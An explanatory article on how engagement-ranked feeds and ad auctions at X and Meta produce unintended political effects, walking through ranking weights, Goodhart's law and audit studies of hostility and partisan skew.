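# How commercial AI objectives produce unintended political effects

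## Commercial objectives and the systems that pursue them

Social networks, video sites and many news apps use machine-learning software to choose which posts, videos and advertisements each person sees. The companies that run this software tune it to raise commercial quantities such as clicks, viewing time and advertising revenue. Political messages pass through the same software as recipes and football results, so a rule that a company adopts to earn more can also change which candidates and quarrels people come across. Such a change is a side effect: an outcome that the system's operation causes but that no one set as its goal. (A foreign agency that posts forged documents to swing a vote has set that goal. Its case is one of deliberate misuse, even when the same software carries the forgeries.)

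### How an ad-funded platform earns money

Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported revenue of $56.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, of which $55.0 billion came from advertising. Most people use its apps for free, while marketers pay either for impressions (single displays of an ad to a user) or for actions that users take, such as clicks.

Advertising revenue is the number of ads displayed (impressions) multiplied by the average price per ad. In that quarter, Meta's impressions rose 19% from a year earlier and its average price rose 12%, which together account for the 33% growth in advertising revenue (1.19 × 1.12 ≈ 1.33). Meta attributed the extra impressions to more users, higher engagement and more frequent ads. It attributed the higher price to advertiser demand, which it believed came mostly from better targeting and measurement, with some help from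 exchange rates.

These two factors explain why companies came to maximise attention and predicted response. To show more ads without placing them closer together, a company needs people to visit more often and stay longer. To charge more for each ad, it needs to show the ad to people who are likely to respond, which requires predictions about individuals. At Meta's size, even one per cent more advertising revenue would have brought in about $550 million in that quarter. By September 2026 an average of 3.64 billion people a day used at least one of its apps, and in its third-quarter results Meta (2026) credited its AI spending with "stronger engagement, better recommendations, and more efficient monetization".

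More attention does not always bring more revenue. Meta earns less from Reels, its short videos, than from its older formats, but it has kept investing in them. A subscription service must keep people paying from month to month. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) note in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that current designs struggle with such long-run outcomes, and that in many businesses better content ranking does not directly increase income. The computer scientist Laura Edelson compares feeds to vehicles, which manufacturers build for different purposes. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, she writes that the business model drives the design and that the safest choice is sometimes not the most profitable one.

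### The recommender and the ad system

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user from a large pool. Outsiders know a good deal about how these systems work, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, although people often treat them as too complicated to understand. The process has four basic steps.

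1. The software gathers candidates. From a pool far too large to examine item by item, it collects a manageable number: recent posts from accounts the user follows, say, and items that people with similar habits liked.
2. For each candidate, a model predicts how likely this particular user is to click, reply, share or keep watching.
3. A formula combines those predictions into one score.
4. The software puts the highest scores at the top of the screen, records what the user does next, and adds the record to the data behind later predictions.

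The recorded actions, which the industry calls engagement, are clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. If someone watches a video of a kitchen fire for forty seconds, posts an angry comment and forwards the video to her sister, the log records three kinds of engagement but not whether she was glad to have seen it.

An objective is the measurable quantity that engineers build or train a system to increase. For a supermarket app that picks coupons to increase spending, the objective is the size of the shopper's bill. For a feed, it is usually a combination of predicted engagement measures. Stray and colleagues observe that most AI technologies work by optimising a set of metrics, and that those metrics define what the system is for, whatever its designers intended.

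The ad system runs alongside the recommender, often with its own objective. An advertiser, such as a shoe shop or a Senate campaign, sets an audience, a budget and a goal. The campaign might target all adults in Ohio, with a budget of $5,000 and website visits as the goal. That budget will reach only a fraction of those adults, so the platform chooses which people in the target audience see the ad. This choice is called ad delivery. The platform makes it by holding an auction for each available ad slot. The auction takes into account both the advertiser's bid and the platform's prediction of how the person will respond.

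Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure that ranking gives to content compared with a stated baseline, usually a chronological feed, where the newest post comes first. If a baker's post about hot cross buns would reach 200 of her followers in a chronological feed and the ranked feed shows it to 600, ranking has amplified it threefold. The result depends on the baseline, since the same post might have received less exposure than the average post in the ranked feed. It is also hard to separate what the software did from what users did by creating, choosing and sharing posts, a difficulty that Stray and colleagues raise about recommender effects in general. If two hundred customers forwarded the baker's post to their friends, we can't tell from the view count alone how much of the amplification came from ranking and how much from the customers.

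### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Platforms cannot directly measure whether what a person read was worth their time, so engineers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Schools similarly use exam marks as a proxy for what pupils have learned. Marks are a fair guide until schools try to raise them directly, for example by drilling pupils on past papers. Marks can then rise without pupils knowing any more than before.

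This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in the 1970s in connection with monetary policy. The usual short version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In an invented example, a pool contains 1,000 posts. For 990 of them, the click rate in per cent equals the value readers would give the post on a scale from 0 to 10, and these ratings are evenly spread. The other ten have misleading headlines. They draw clicks from 15% of readers, and everyone who clicks finds them worthless. Across the whole pool, the correlation between clicks and value is about 0.88, which most analysts would call excellent. Yet if the software shows only the posts with the highest click rates, it shows the ten misleading ones.

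| Posts shown | Average value to readers |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5.0 |
| Top 500 by clicks | 7.4 |
| Top 100 | 8.6 |
| Top 20 | 5.0 |
| Top 10 | 0 |

Mild or even fairly strong selection on clicks makes readers better off, but very strong selection undoes the gain and then leaves them with only misleading posts. The correlation of 0.88 holds for the pool as a whole, while a feed shows people the top of the list. Better prediction makes the outcome worse in this example, because a crude model would have failed to rank some of the ten misleading posts near the top.

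The collapse is not inevitable. Write the proxy P as the sum of value V and everything else that attracts clicks, E, each measured from its own average. If V and E are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected value of a post whose proxy score is p equals

p × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)),

where var stands for variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, a post that scores ten points above average on clicks is on average five points better for the reader. Value lags behind the proxy, yet it never turns downwards, however hard the software selects. The damage in the table comes from a small group of items with extreme click rates and little worth. Whether a real feed resembles the table or the formula depends on what is in its pool, and mathematics alone cannot answer that.

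Opinions differ on how well real feeds serve their users. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 post on an effective altruism forum, Vendrov and Nixon asserted that clicks, time spent and daily user counts are "only weakly correlated with what users care about". A reader who had worked on Netflix's recommender replied that he did not know how anyone would measure this. People plainly prefer Netflix's suggestions to a random selection, he wrote, but they say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If a service gave them what they said they wanted and lost subscribers, it would be unclear which preference was the true one. Because Netflix earns money from subscriptions and gains nothing directly from extra viewing, he thought its incentives differed from what people want only where people's own spending did too.

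His last point is weaker for an ad-funded feed, because users don't decide each month whether to keep paying for it. The measurement problem remains for both. Anyone who claims that engagement has diverged from value needs a measure of value that isn't based on engagement. Surveys are the obvious candidate, but they reach few users.

### What counts as a political effect

The discussion of Goodhart's law so far has concerned the user's own interests, but political effects also reach people who never opened the app. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who are not party to the transaction that causes it. For example, a bar that plays loud music until three in the morning sells drinks to willing customers but keeps the neighbours awake. Similarly, if a feed makes money from posts that coarsen an election campaign, the platform and its advertisers benefit, but every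 resident lives under the government that results. Stray and colleagues therefore count non-users among a recommender's stakeholders, along with users, content producers and platforms.

A political effect, for present purposes, is a difference that the pursuit of a commercial objective makes to any of the following:

- what political material people see;
- what they believe or feel about politics, including affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing side, usually measured by how warmly people rate each party;
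- what parties, candidates and publishers produce;
- how elections turn out.

Suppose a town's residents argue under every post about the mayor's new parking charges, and the feed moves those posts up because replies raise their scores. Residents then see more about parking and less about the school budget, which a researcher can establish by comparing feeds. Seeing more of these posts does not necessarily make anyone think worse of the mayor, because people scroll past posts and many of those who replied had already made up their minds. To learn whether opinions changed, the researcher has to survey people who saw different feeds.

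Meanwhile, the challenger's staff see from their statistics that their posts on parking reach more people than their posts on housing, and they stop writing about housing. This can happen without any voter changing their opinion. Evidence of this effect would have to come from what the campaign published before and after.

The mayor may still win, perhaps because the angriest residents do not vote, or because they live in a ward that was never in doubt. Election results are also the hardest of the four effects to study, since each election happens once, has many causes, and cannot be compared with one in a second town that is identical except for its feed. Evidence for one kind of effect is not evidence for another. A count of posts in feeds cannot support a claim about an election result, and a survey that finds no change in attitudes does not show whether politicians have changed what they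 say.

### Where the concern came from

The internet activist Eli Pariser first brought this worry to a wide public in his book *The Filter Bubble* (2011). He argued that websites were tailoring what they showed to what they had inferred about each visitor, so that people would meet fewer unfamiliar ideas without noticing. In his best-known demonstration, he asked friends to search Google for "Egypt". One friend's first page of results prominently featured the revolution then under way there, while another's had no links to it.

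The demonstration relied on only a few friends, and early attempts to repeat it were disappointing. In 2011 the journalist Jacob Weisberg had five associates with different politics run the same searches and found only minor variations, none of them obviously ideological. Researchers from Oxford, Stanford and Microsoft later examined the browsing of 50,000 active news readers in the spring of 2013. Search and social media added somewhat to ideological separation, but people mostly read news by going directly to the sites of mainstream outlets, so they were already sorting themselves without ranking software.

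Pariser criticised personalisation, but writers on AI safety shifted the criticism to the objective. Their field had long worried about misspecified objectives, where designers give a machine a measurable target that differs from what they want and the machine pursues it very effectively. Recommenders looked like an example that billions of people already used every day. The objective can cause problems even without personalisation, since a list of most-clicked stories that is identical for every reader can still fill up with bait. The two criticisms also suggest different remedies. Some policymakers have turned to bans on personalisation or to chronological feeds. *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by a group of experts for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, calls the choice between those and today's default feeds a false one, and favours personalised feeds that optimise for long-term value to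 the user.

Vendrov and Nixon's post is a clear statement of the AI safety view. They argued that thousands of engineers and a significant share of the world's computing power were devoted to increasing poor metrics, and that learning to fix recommenders would also teach researchers how to align more powerful AI with human wishes. They also estimated the direct harm, without counting political effects. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years every year. If better-aligned systems would improve that time by 1%, the existing ones were causing the loss of a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% was a guess, and Vendrov expressed "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

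The post also listed political radicalization among the side effects of recommenders, along with harm to relationships and reduced cognitive capacity. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah checked the four links supporting that sentence. Two led to news articles, to which he gave no weight. Another led to a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and the last to a paper on phones and cognition that gave no reason to blame recommenders in particular. He was not convinced either that there was a major problem or that there was none. One of the post's two authors replied that he had come to the same view of the evidence over the previous year. A note dated 18 October 2021 now appears under the original sentence. It describes the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders as "quite weak and speculative" and adds that the post's main argument does not strongly depend on it.

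## How feeds ranked by engagement select political content

Better evidence began to appear in October 2021, the same month as that note, when Huszár and colleagues reported in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* how ranking affected politicians' posts. Elon Musk bought Twitter a year later and renamed it X. The company has since published the formula that orders its main feed, and outside academics have measured which posts it ranks highest. Outsiders know less about the formulas of other large networks, so most of the evidence concerns X.

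### The scoring rule

The formula that combines the model's predictions for a post into one score is a weighted sum:

score = sum over actions of (ranking weight × predicted probability of that action)

The model estimates how likely a user is to like, reply to, click on or complain about a post. People at the company choose a numerical weight for each action, which determines how much its estimated likelihood counts in the ranking.

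Twitter's April 2023 weights show how differently a company can value these actions. The software vendor PostEverywhere reproduces them from the file Twitter posted on GitHub. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the same figures for likes, reposts, replies and profile clicks.

| Action | Weight in April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Reply that the post's author then responds to | 75 |
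| Reply | 13.5 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply | 11 |
| Open the conversation and stay two minutes | 10 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Watch half of a video | 0.005 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

X has since replaced these numbers, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a councillor posts a photograph of the library she helped to reopen (post A), and a rival posts that only an idiot would have paid for it (post B). For a particular resident, the model puts the chance of a like for A at 10% and the chance of a reply at 0.2%. For B it puts both at 2%. If we ignore all other actions, the scores are:

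- Post A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.002 = 0.050 + 0.027 = 0.077
- Post B: 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.010 + 0.270 = 0.280

Post B scores more than three times as high because it provokes replies, even though the resident is five times as likely to like the photograph. The formula has no term for politics, party or tone, so an insult to a football manager would score just as high if it drew the same reactions. With a like weighted at 0.5, B stays ahead at any reply weight above about 2.2, so the result does not depend on the exact figure of 13.5.

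Negative weights can reverse this order. If B also has a 0.3% chance of drawing a "not interested", and A has none, B loses 0.222 and ends at 0.058, below the photograph. That chance is equivalent to three residents in a thousand pressing the button. An annoyed resident who writes a furious reply instead raises the scores of similar posts in future, because the model will predict a higher chance of a reply to them.

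In August 2026, X published a newer set of weights, with a report at −234 and a like at 0.5. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one developer's AI-assisted reading of the code, explains that the weights multiply predictions about a single viewer, and that the formula does not count what other people have already done. A claim that circulated after the release, that one report cancels 468 likes, therefore misreads the weights as an exchange rate. Rare actions also need large weights to have much effect on a post's score. A one-in-10,000 chance of a report lowers the score by 0.023, roughly what a 5% chance of a like adds.

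### What X has published since 2023

The 2023 weights seem to be a revision that halved the value of a reply soon after Twitter released its algorithm. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an early reading of the release from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained that the company stored the formula separately from the code because engineers had to adjust it so often. He described the system as standard and similar to those most major platforms use. Facebook, for instance, raised the value of comments in its ranking in 2018.

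X later rebuilt its system. It released the new architecture in January 2026 but withheld the weights, as VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* pointed out. A description that X posted in May confirmed that the system had kept its general form. A model based on Grok, the language model from Musk's AI company, predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and the final score is a weighted combination of those predictions. X released the weights on 13 August, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab.

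In the August version a like still counted 0.5, but an ordinary reply counted only 5. Copying a post's link had the largest reported positive weight, 20. Social Media Today, citing an analysis by a Business Insider reporter, gave the same values. With these weights the insult still scores higher than the library photograph, 0.11 to 0.06, but by a smaller margin.

In 2023 the ranking formula appeared to have no term for pausing over a post. Narayanan welcomed this because he thought such a term would reward trashy content that people can't help staring at. On JOPR's reading, the August 2026 code now adds 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing, so 25 seconds count as much as a 2% chance of a reply.

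After computing the sum, the software multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, which limits how much of the feed one prolific politician can fill. The weights also change. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 some time after 24 November, and that a like by then had a weight of 0.708. This is one user's reading, made with the help of an AI model, but it is consistent with Narayanan's description of a formula that is constantly adjusted.

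Even a complete and current list of weights would not show which political posts people see, so researchers have to collect feeds to find out. The selection depends on the model's predictions, which it learns to make from records of what users did. Narayanan considers these records much more important than the code, because two different algorithms trained on the same records will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets. In 2023 Twitter kept both the trained models and the records private. Outsiders can run some of the systems in the August 2026 release themselves, including the ranker, according to Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, whose statement to TechCrunch was reported in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Several commenters on Slashdot objected that outsiders cannot check whether X itself runs the same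 version.

### Hostile posts, and readers who did not want them

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one without the company's help. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. For each person, it collected the first ten posts the ranked feed would have shown and the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the posts from both feeds in random order. They judged whether each post was political, which way it leaned and what emotions its author expressed. They also reported how it made them feel about their own political side and the other one, and whether they wanted to see posts like it. Some took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 sessions.

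Every participant rated both feeds, so the results can't come from different kinds of people rating each one. The political posts in the two feeds differed as follows.

| Political posts that | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| expressed hostility to the author's opponents | 38% | 46% |
| came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

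The ranked feed was angrier and more hostile than the chronological one, but more than half of the political posts in the chronological feed also expressed anger, and all of them came from accounts that people had chosen to follow. Across posts of every kind, ranking amplified anger the most, by 0.47 standard deviations (the usual unit for how widely ratings are spread), compared with 0.23 for anxiety and 0.22 for sadness. After reading posts from the ranked feed, people felt worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own. These are immediate reactions to single posts and may not last.

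Ranking showed readers more posts from the other side, and the increase was larger than for their own side, so these figures do not show Pariser's filter bubble. Part of the increase may come from strangers' posts, which the ranked feed could include and the chronological feed could not.

The participants' ratings also provide a measure of value that is independent of engagement, which the Netflix engineer in the earlier debate did not think anyone could obtain. Overall, people wanted the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement therefore looks like a tolerable proxy for value across the whole feed but a poor one for political posts. The engineer's objection still has some force, because people may tell a survey that they are tired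 of political arguments and then read every one. But that would explain this pattern only if people were less candid about politics than about other subjects.

Milli and colleagues used those ratings to re-rank the roughly twenty posts that each person had rated. They gave a post 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the most points. This selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-ranked one. Both selections could have come from the same twenty posts, so the supply of hostile material does not explain the difference.

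Nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents, including their attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the opponents stayed. A feed built on such ratings might calm people down by showing them fewer people who disagree with them. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts by choosing the less hostile one, satisfaction stayed about the same and the echo-chamber effect disappeared. The pool had only twenty posts, though, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them. A platform with millions to choose from might find civil posts by opponents that people would welcome.

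The participants were younger than American adults overall and more Democratic, with 56% identifying as Democrats compared with 41% in a national election survey. The effects on partisanship, hostility and feelings towards the other side appeared among both left-leaning and right-leaning users, so the make-up of the sample is unlikely to have caused them.

### The part that replies play

That audit shows the effect of ranking, but not which of the many actions in the formula caused it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point to replies in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, according to a passage quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). A browser extension collected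 each person's For You feed, which X fills with posts from across the site, and their Following feed, which holds only posts from accounts the person follows.

Participants also answered a questionnaire on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The researchers scored the posts on the same values and compared the scores with each person's answers. Posts that clashed with someone's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that matched them.

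Perhaps people simply follow accounts that annoy them, or engage mostly with posts they dislike. The researchers checked both possibilities, and their own account for general readers, Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, reports that neither held. Most followed accounts matched the user's values, and people engaged with plenty of posts they agreed with. Replies were the exception. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but they often went to posts that clashed with the writer's values, and the For You feed tended to resemble the posts that people had replied to. (Stanford HAI's summary has people engaging more with disagreeable content in general, which is broader than what the other two accounts describe.)

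So few replies could matter so much because the scoring rule gives a reply more weight than a like. If a model's predictions are accurate, the predicted probabilities add up, over many posts, to the number of actions people actually take, so counts of actions can be used to estimate each action's share of the score. If 6.8 of every 100 interactions are replies and all the others are treated as likes, the weights of April 2023 give the replies 6.8 × 13.5 = 91.8 points and the likes 93.2 × 0.5 = 46.6. Replies would then supply about two-thirds of the total, or about 42% with the weights of August 2026. Neither set of weights was necessarily in force in the autumn of 2024. After the study appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the feed had at one time favoured replies. He called the reply predictor the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that attract attention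 by making people angry, and said X had since changed how it treats replies.

In the posts that ranking amplified, the mismatch with users' values was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. Such a ratio can be large simply because the smaller number is close to zero, and it does not show how far either party's feed was from its members' values. In Fast Company Middle East, the researchers attribute the difference to Democrats objecting more than Republicans to the content they reply to, which strengthens the loop. Epstein was more cautious when he spoke to 404 Media. He suggested that there might be more right-wing content on X overall, or that Democrats might be more willing to argue with posts they disagree with, but he did not want to speculate further.

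Posts about tradition, obedience to rules and public safety gained the most from X's ranking, the researchers write in Fast Company Middle East. Posts about caring for others, including strangers in distant places, and about reliability and the environment lost the most. The first set of topics sounds more like a Republican campaign speech than a Democratic one, so a feed with that slant would probably clash more with Democrats' values even if no Democrats replied to posts.

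The study was observational. People can only reply to posts they see, so those whose feeds are already full of opponents will reply to opponents more, whatever filled their feeds. An experimenter could test whether replying changes the feed by asking a random half of the users to stop replying for a month and then comparing the two groups' feeds. The Following feed may also be an imperfect baseline. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) describes both of X's feeds as algorithmically ranked, with the Following feed giving priority to recent posts. If X already ranked the Following feed in the autumn of 2024, both feeds in the comparison would show some of the effect of ranking.

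### Three explanations for a partisan tilt

A feed can contain a lot of political conflict without favouring one party. Milli and colleagues measured partisanship as distance from the centre in either direction, so their main results do not show which side gained.

Huszár and colleagues compared the left and the right, using a Twitter experiment that no outside researchers have matched. When Twitter introduced machine-learning ranking in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen group, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on a reverse-chronological feed. This let the researchers compare how far politicians' posts travelled with and without ranking. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking gave more extra reach to the mainstream right than to the mainstream left. It also favoured right-leaning news sources over left-leaning ones, as *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025)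 notes in its review of earlier work, but the researchers found no sign that it favoured extreme groups.

The accounts without ranking were chosen at random, so ranking must have caused the difference between them and the other accounts. The conservative lean also predates Musk's purchase of Twitter, so his ownership cannot have created it. A later randomised experiment on X again found that ranking promoted conservative content.

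The reason a ranking favors one side is harder to establish. That side's posts may draw more replies, there may be more of them, or the operator may have adjusted the ranking. Take a hypothetical site with two parties, Green and Orange, and 1,000 political posts a day, where the feed shows every post whose score passes a cut-off.

| Cause | Green posts that pass | Orange posts that pass | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
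|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green posts draw more replies | 3% of 500 | 1% of 500 | 15 to 5 | 1 to 1 |
| More people post for Green | 2% of 750 | 2% of 250 | 15 to 5 | 3 to 1 |
| The operator raises Green scores | 3% of 500 | 1% of 500 | 15 to 5 | 1 to 1 |

A ranked feed could show a user three Green posts for every Orange one because Green publishes more posts, because its posts provoke more replies, or because the operator has helped it. If supply is the cause, a chronological feed drawn from the same pool will have the same ratio. Comparing the two feeds cannot distinguish between the other two causes.

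Huszár and colleagues could rule out supply in this way because they compared the reach of the same politicians with and without ranking, but their comparison leaves the other two causes open. Epstein and colleagues could not rule out that X has more right-wing content. The Following feed draws on accounts that a user has picked, while the For You feed draws on the whole site. If the site as a whole is further to the right than the accounts a Democrat follows, her For You feed will be further to the right than her Following feed, even if ranking treats every post alike.

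Audits with artificial accounts have the same difficulty. For the German study, researchers set up sock puppets, fake users that follow selected politicians, and recorded what X showed them in the run-up to the election. Only about a fifth of the posts in their For You feeds came from accounts they followed. Among the 100 accounts that appeared most often, members or supporters of the far-right party AfD and accounts supporting far-right ideology or conspiracy theories made up 48% of appearances.

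The number has no baseline for how much such accounts posted or how many likes they received from real people. The study mentions engagement as a possible reason, since politicians of the AfD and of BSW, a left-wing populist party, may attract more likes and reposts than those of the SPD, CDU and Greens. If a left-wing party benefits alongside the AfD, engagement is a more natural explanation than favouritism towards the right, though not the only one. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* describes a common criticism of automated audits, that researchers who don't control for users' behaviour can't tell whether the algorithm favours certain content or reflects preferences it has learned from users.

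The accounts a user follows can also affect the political content of a feed more than ranking does. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) presents an audit from the 2022 US midterm elections. Ranking changed the partisan balance of the feeds and the amount of low-quality information in them, but these effects were small compared with the differences between accounts whose follow networks had different political leanings.

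The best evidence that engagement drives the selection comes from combining two of the studies. Milli and colleagues held the pool of posts constant and found that hostility fell when they ranked posts by what people said they wanted. Epstein and colleagues found that replies are the kind of engagement that goes most often to posts people dislike. Together, these findings are good evidence that engagement ranking selects for hostility. The evidence that it favors one party is weaker, because that claim also requires one party's posts to provoke more replies, which neither study tested directly.

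None of these studies can detect adjustments by the operator, which can favour a party without referring to politics. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts from paying subscribers by two to four. If subscribers lean towards one party, that party gains, even if the engineers were thinking only of subscription revenue. Narayanan warned that the gain in reach could be smaller or larger than the multiplier, because it depends on how users respond. The August 2026 code contains one openly political rule, a filter that removes certain posts from recommendations during Brazil's elections. X added it to deal with Brazilian electoral law.

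A hidden adjustment to a feed is hard to identify from outside because a rise in views can have other causes. According to one analysis, views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after he endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024. Some commenters on Slashdot took the jump as proof that engineers had boosted his account. Another replied that the endorsement was enormous news and that people would have flocked to his posts anyway.

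Published weights could make such disputes easier to settle, provided that X uses them and records when they change. If X cuts the weight of a reply one day, the available posts and users' habits will be much the same the next, so researchers who collect feeds on both days could attribute a sudden change in the party balance to the new weight.

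## How ad auctions decide who sees a political message

Feeds also carry political ads from campaigns, and a separate system chooses who sees them. Advertisers define an audience, and the platform picks individuals within it. Public debate about these ads has mostly focused on the advertisers, above all Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters. Votta (2024) objects in *Unveiling the Black Box* that this account assumes advertisers have strong control over who sees which ad.

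Most of the evidence concerns Facebook and Instagram. Meta has described its auction in outline and keeps a public library of the ads it runs, but outsiders can't see the bids or the predictions.

### From the campaign's goal to the winning ad

A campaign gives Meta a goal, an audience and a budget. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) lists the ways to describe the audience: age, gender, location and language, interests and behaviour, or the campaign's own data, such as records of who has visited its site. Meta has removed options that refer to political affiliation and several other sensitive subjects. The campaign also chooses a schedule and the event it pays for, according to Facebook's *Bidding*, a guide for software developers.

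The goal an advertiser chooses affects who will see the ad. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, describe two goals they expect political campaigns to use often. With "Reach", Facebook tries to show the ad to as many people as possible, while with "Traffic" it looks for the people most likely to click. If a candidate chooses Traffic because she wants voters to read her housing plan, Facebook will look for likely clickers, many of whom may already support her.

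When a person scrolls towards an ad slot, Meta's software gathers the ads whose audiences include that person. For each ad, a model predicts how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants. Meta calls this prediction the estimated action rate and bases it on records such as which ads the person has clicked and which apps they have installed. Another model scores the ad's quality, using signs such as how often people hide it and whether its language looks sensational.

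The auction ranks the ads by what Meta calls total value. A guide to bid strategy from Facebook gives the rule:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + user value

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for one desired action. User value covers the ad's quality, people's experience after they click, their positive and negative reactions, and how often they have already seen the ad. The ad with the highest total fills the slot.

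Suppose a candidate bids $2 for each visit to her website, and her audience is everyone in the county. The model estimates a 1% chance of a click from Maria, who often clicks on posts by the candidate's party, and a 0.4% chance from Tom, who clicks on the other party's posts. Multiplying by the bid makes a view by Maria worth 2 cents and a view by Tom worth 0.8 cents, or $20 and $8 per thousand views. If a shoe shop's ad is worth $12 per thousand views for both of them, and user value is the same for every ad, Maria sees the candidate's ad and Tom sees the shop's. This happens even though the candidate included both voters in her audience and bid the same amount for a click from either, and even though the auction formula, like X's feed formula, has no term that refers to politics.

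Google ranks ads on its display network in a similar way, by bid, campaign goal and a quality score, according to its *About the Display Network ad auction*. Meta makes one further adjustment, which it calls pacing. Its *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) describes a multiplier that changes an ad's total value over time so a campaign does not spend its whole budget in the first few days.

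Campaigns can set a maximum bid, but choosing a good one is hard without knowing how the auction works. Ali and colleagues therefore think it natural for a campaign to set a budget and let Facebook do the bidding. Facebook then determines both the bid and the prediction it is multiplied by.

### Why people who disagree cost more to reach

In the simplest version of such an auction, the winner pays the lowest amount that would still have won. Economists call this a second-price auction, because the runner-up's offer sets the price. Suppose the runner-up's offer for a slot is worth $15 per thousand views. If the platform credits a campaign's ad with $4 for its relevance to the viewer, the campaign needs to pay only $11 to match the runner-up, instead of the $15 it would pay without the credit. With $330, the campaign could buy 30,000 views from people for whom its ad earns the credit, or 22,000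 from people for whom it doesn't.

In documentation that Ali and colleagues quote, Facebook told advertisers that it subsidises relevant ads, which therefore often cost less and can beat ads with higher bids. If people respond more to the party they already like, each party gets the discount on its own supporters and pays full price to reach everyone else. The discount is meant to spare people ads they would ignore, but it can make persuading opponents cost more than rallying supporters without anyone at the company having decided that it should.

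Facebook has not disclosed how it converts relevance into money when pricing ads, or how it spreads a campaign's budget across auctions. The example shows how a penalty can arise, but the size of the penalty has to be measured.

Prices can skew an ad's audience even when the model predicts the same response from everyone. In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2018), the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied an ad for careers in science and technology. It targeted men and women equally, but fewer women saw it. They traced the gap to other advertisers, whose higher bids made women more expensive to reach. If the highest competing bid per thousand views is $18 for women and $13 for men, an ad that bids $15 reaches only men, even if women would have clicked on it just as often.

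Meta acknowledges that competition between advertisers, or differences in people's interests and activity, can affect who sees an ad even when the targeting looks neutral. These two causes have different political effects. A discount for relevance steers each party's ads towards its own supporters, whereas competition from shops and employers makes the same groups expensive to reach for every party.

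### Ads for Sanders and Trump

Ali and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this with political ads, in a paper released in 2019 and published at a conference in 2021. They registered as political advertisers and spent about $13,700 on Facebook ads promoting Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump, or voting in general. Most were copies of real campaign ads.

Facebook told advertisers where their viewers lived but not their party, so the researchers inferred party from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records to upload a list of Democrats from one set of media markets, including Charlotte, and Republicans from another, including Raleigh. A view in Charlotte therefore came from a Democrat and a view in Raleigh from a Republican. They also built lists with the parties swapped, so that differences between the regions would cancel out.

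They then ran a Sanders ad, a Trump ad and a neutral ad that encouraged people to vote. All three ran at the same time from the same account, with the same budget, audiences and goal, which was clicks.

| Ad | Share of Democrats among those who saw it |
|---|---|
| Sanders | about 69% |
| Neutral | 47% |
| Trump | about 39% |

The three ads differed only in their content and the pages they linked to. If Democrats had used Facebook more that week, all three would have reached more of them.

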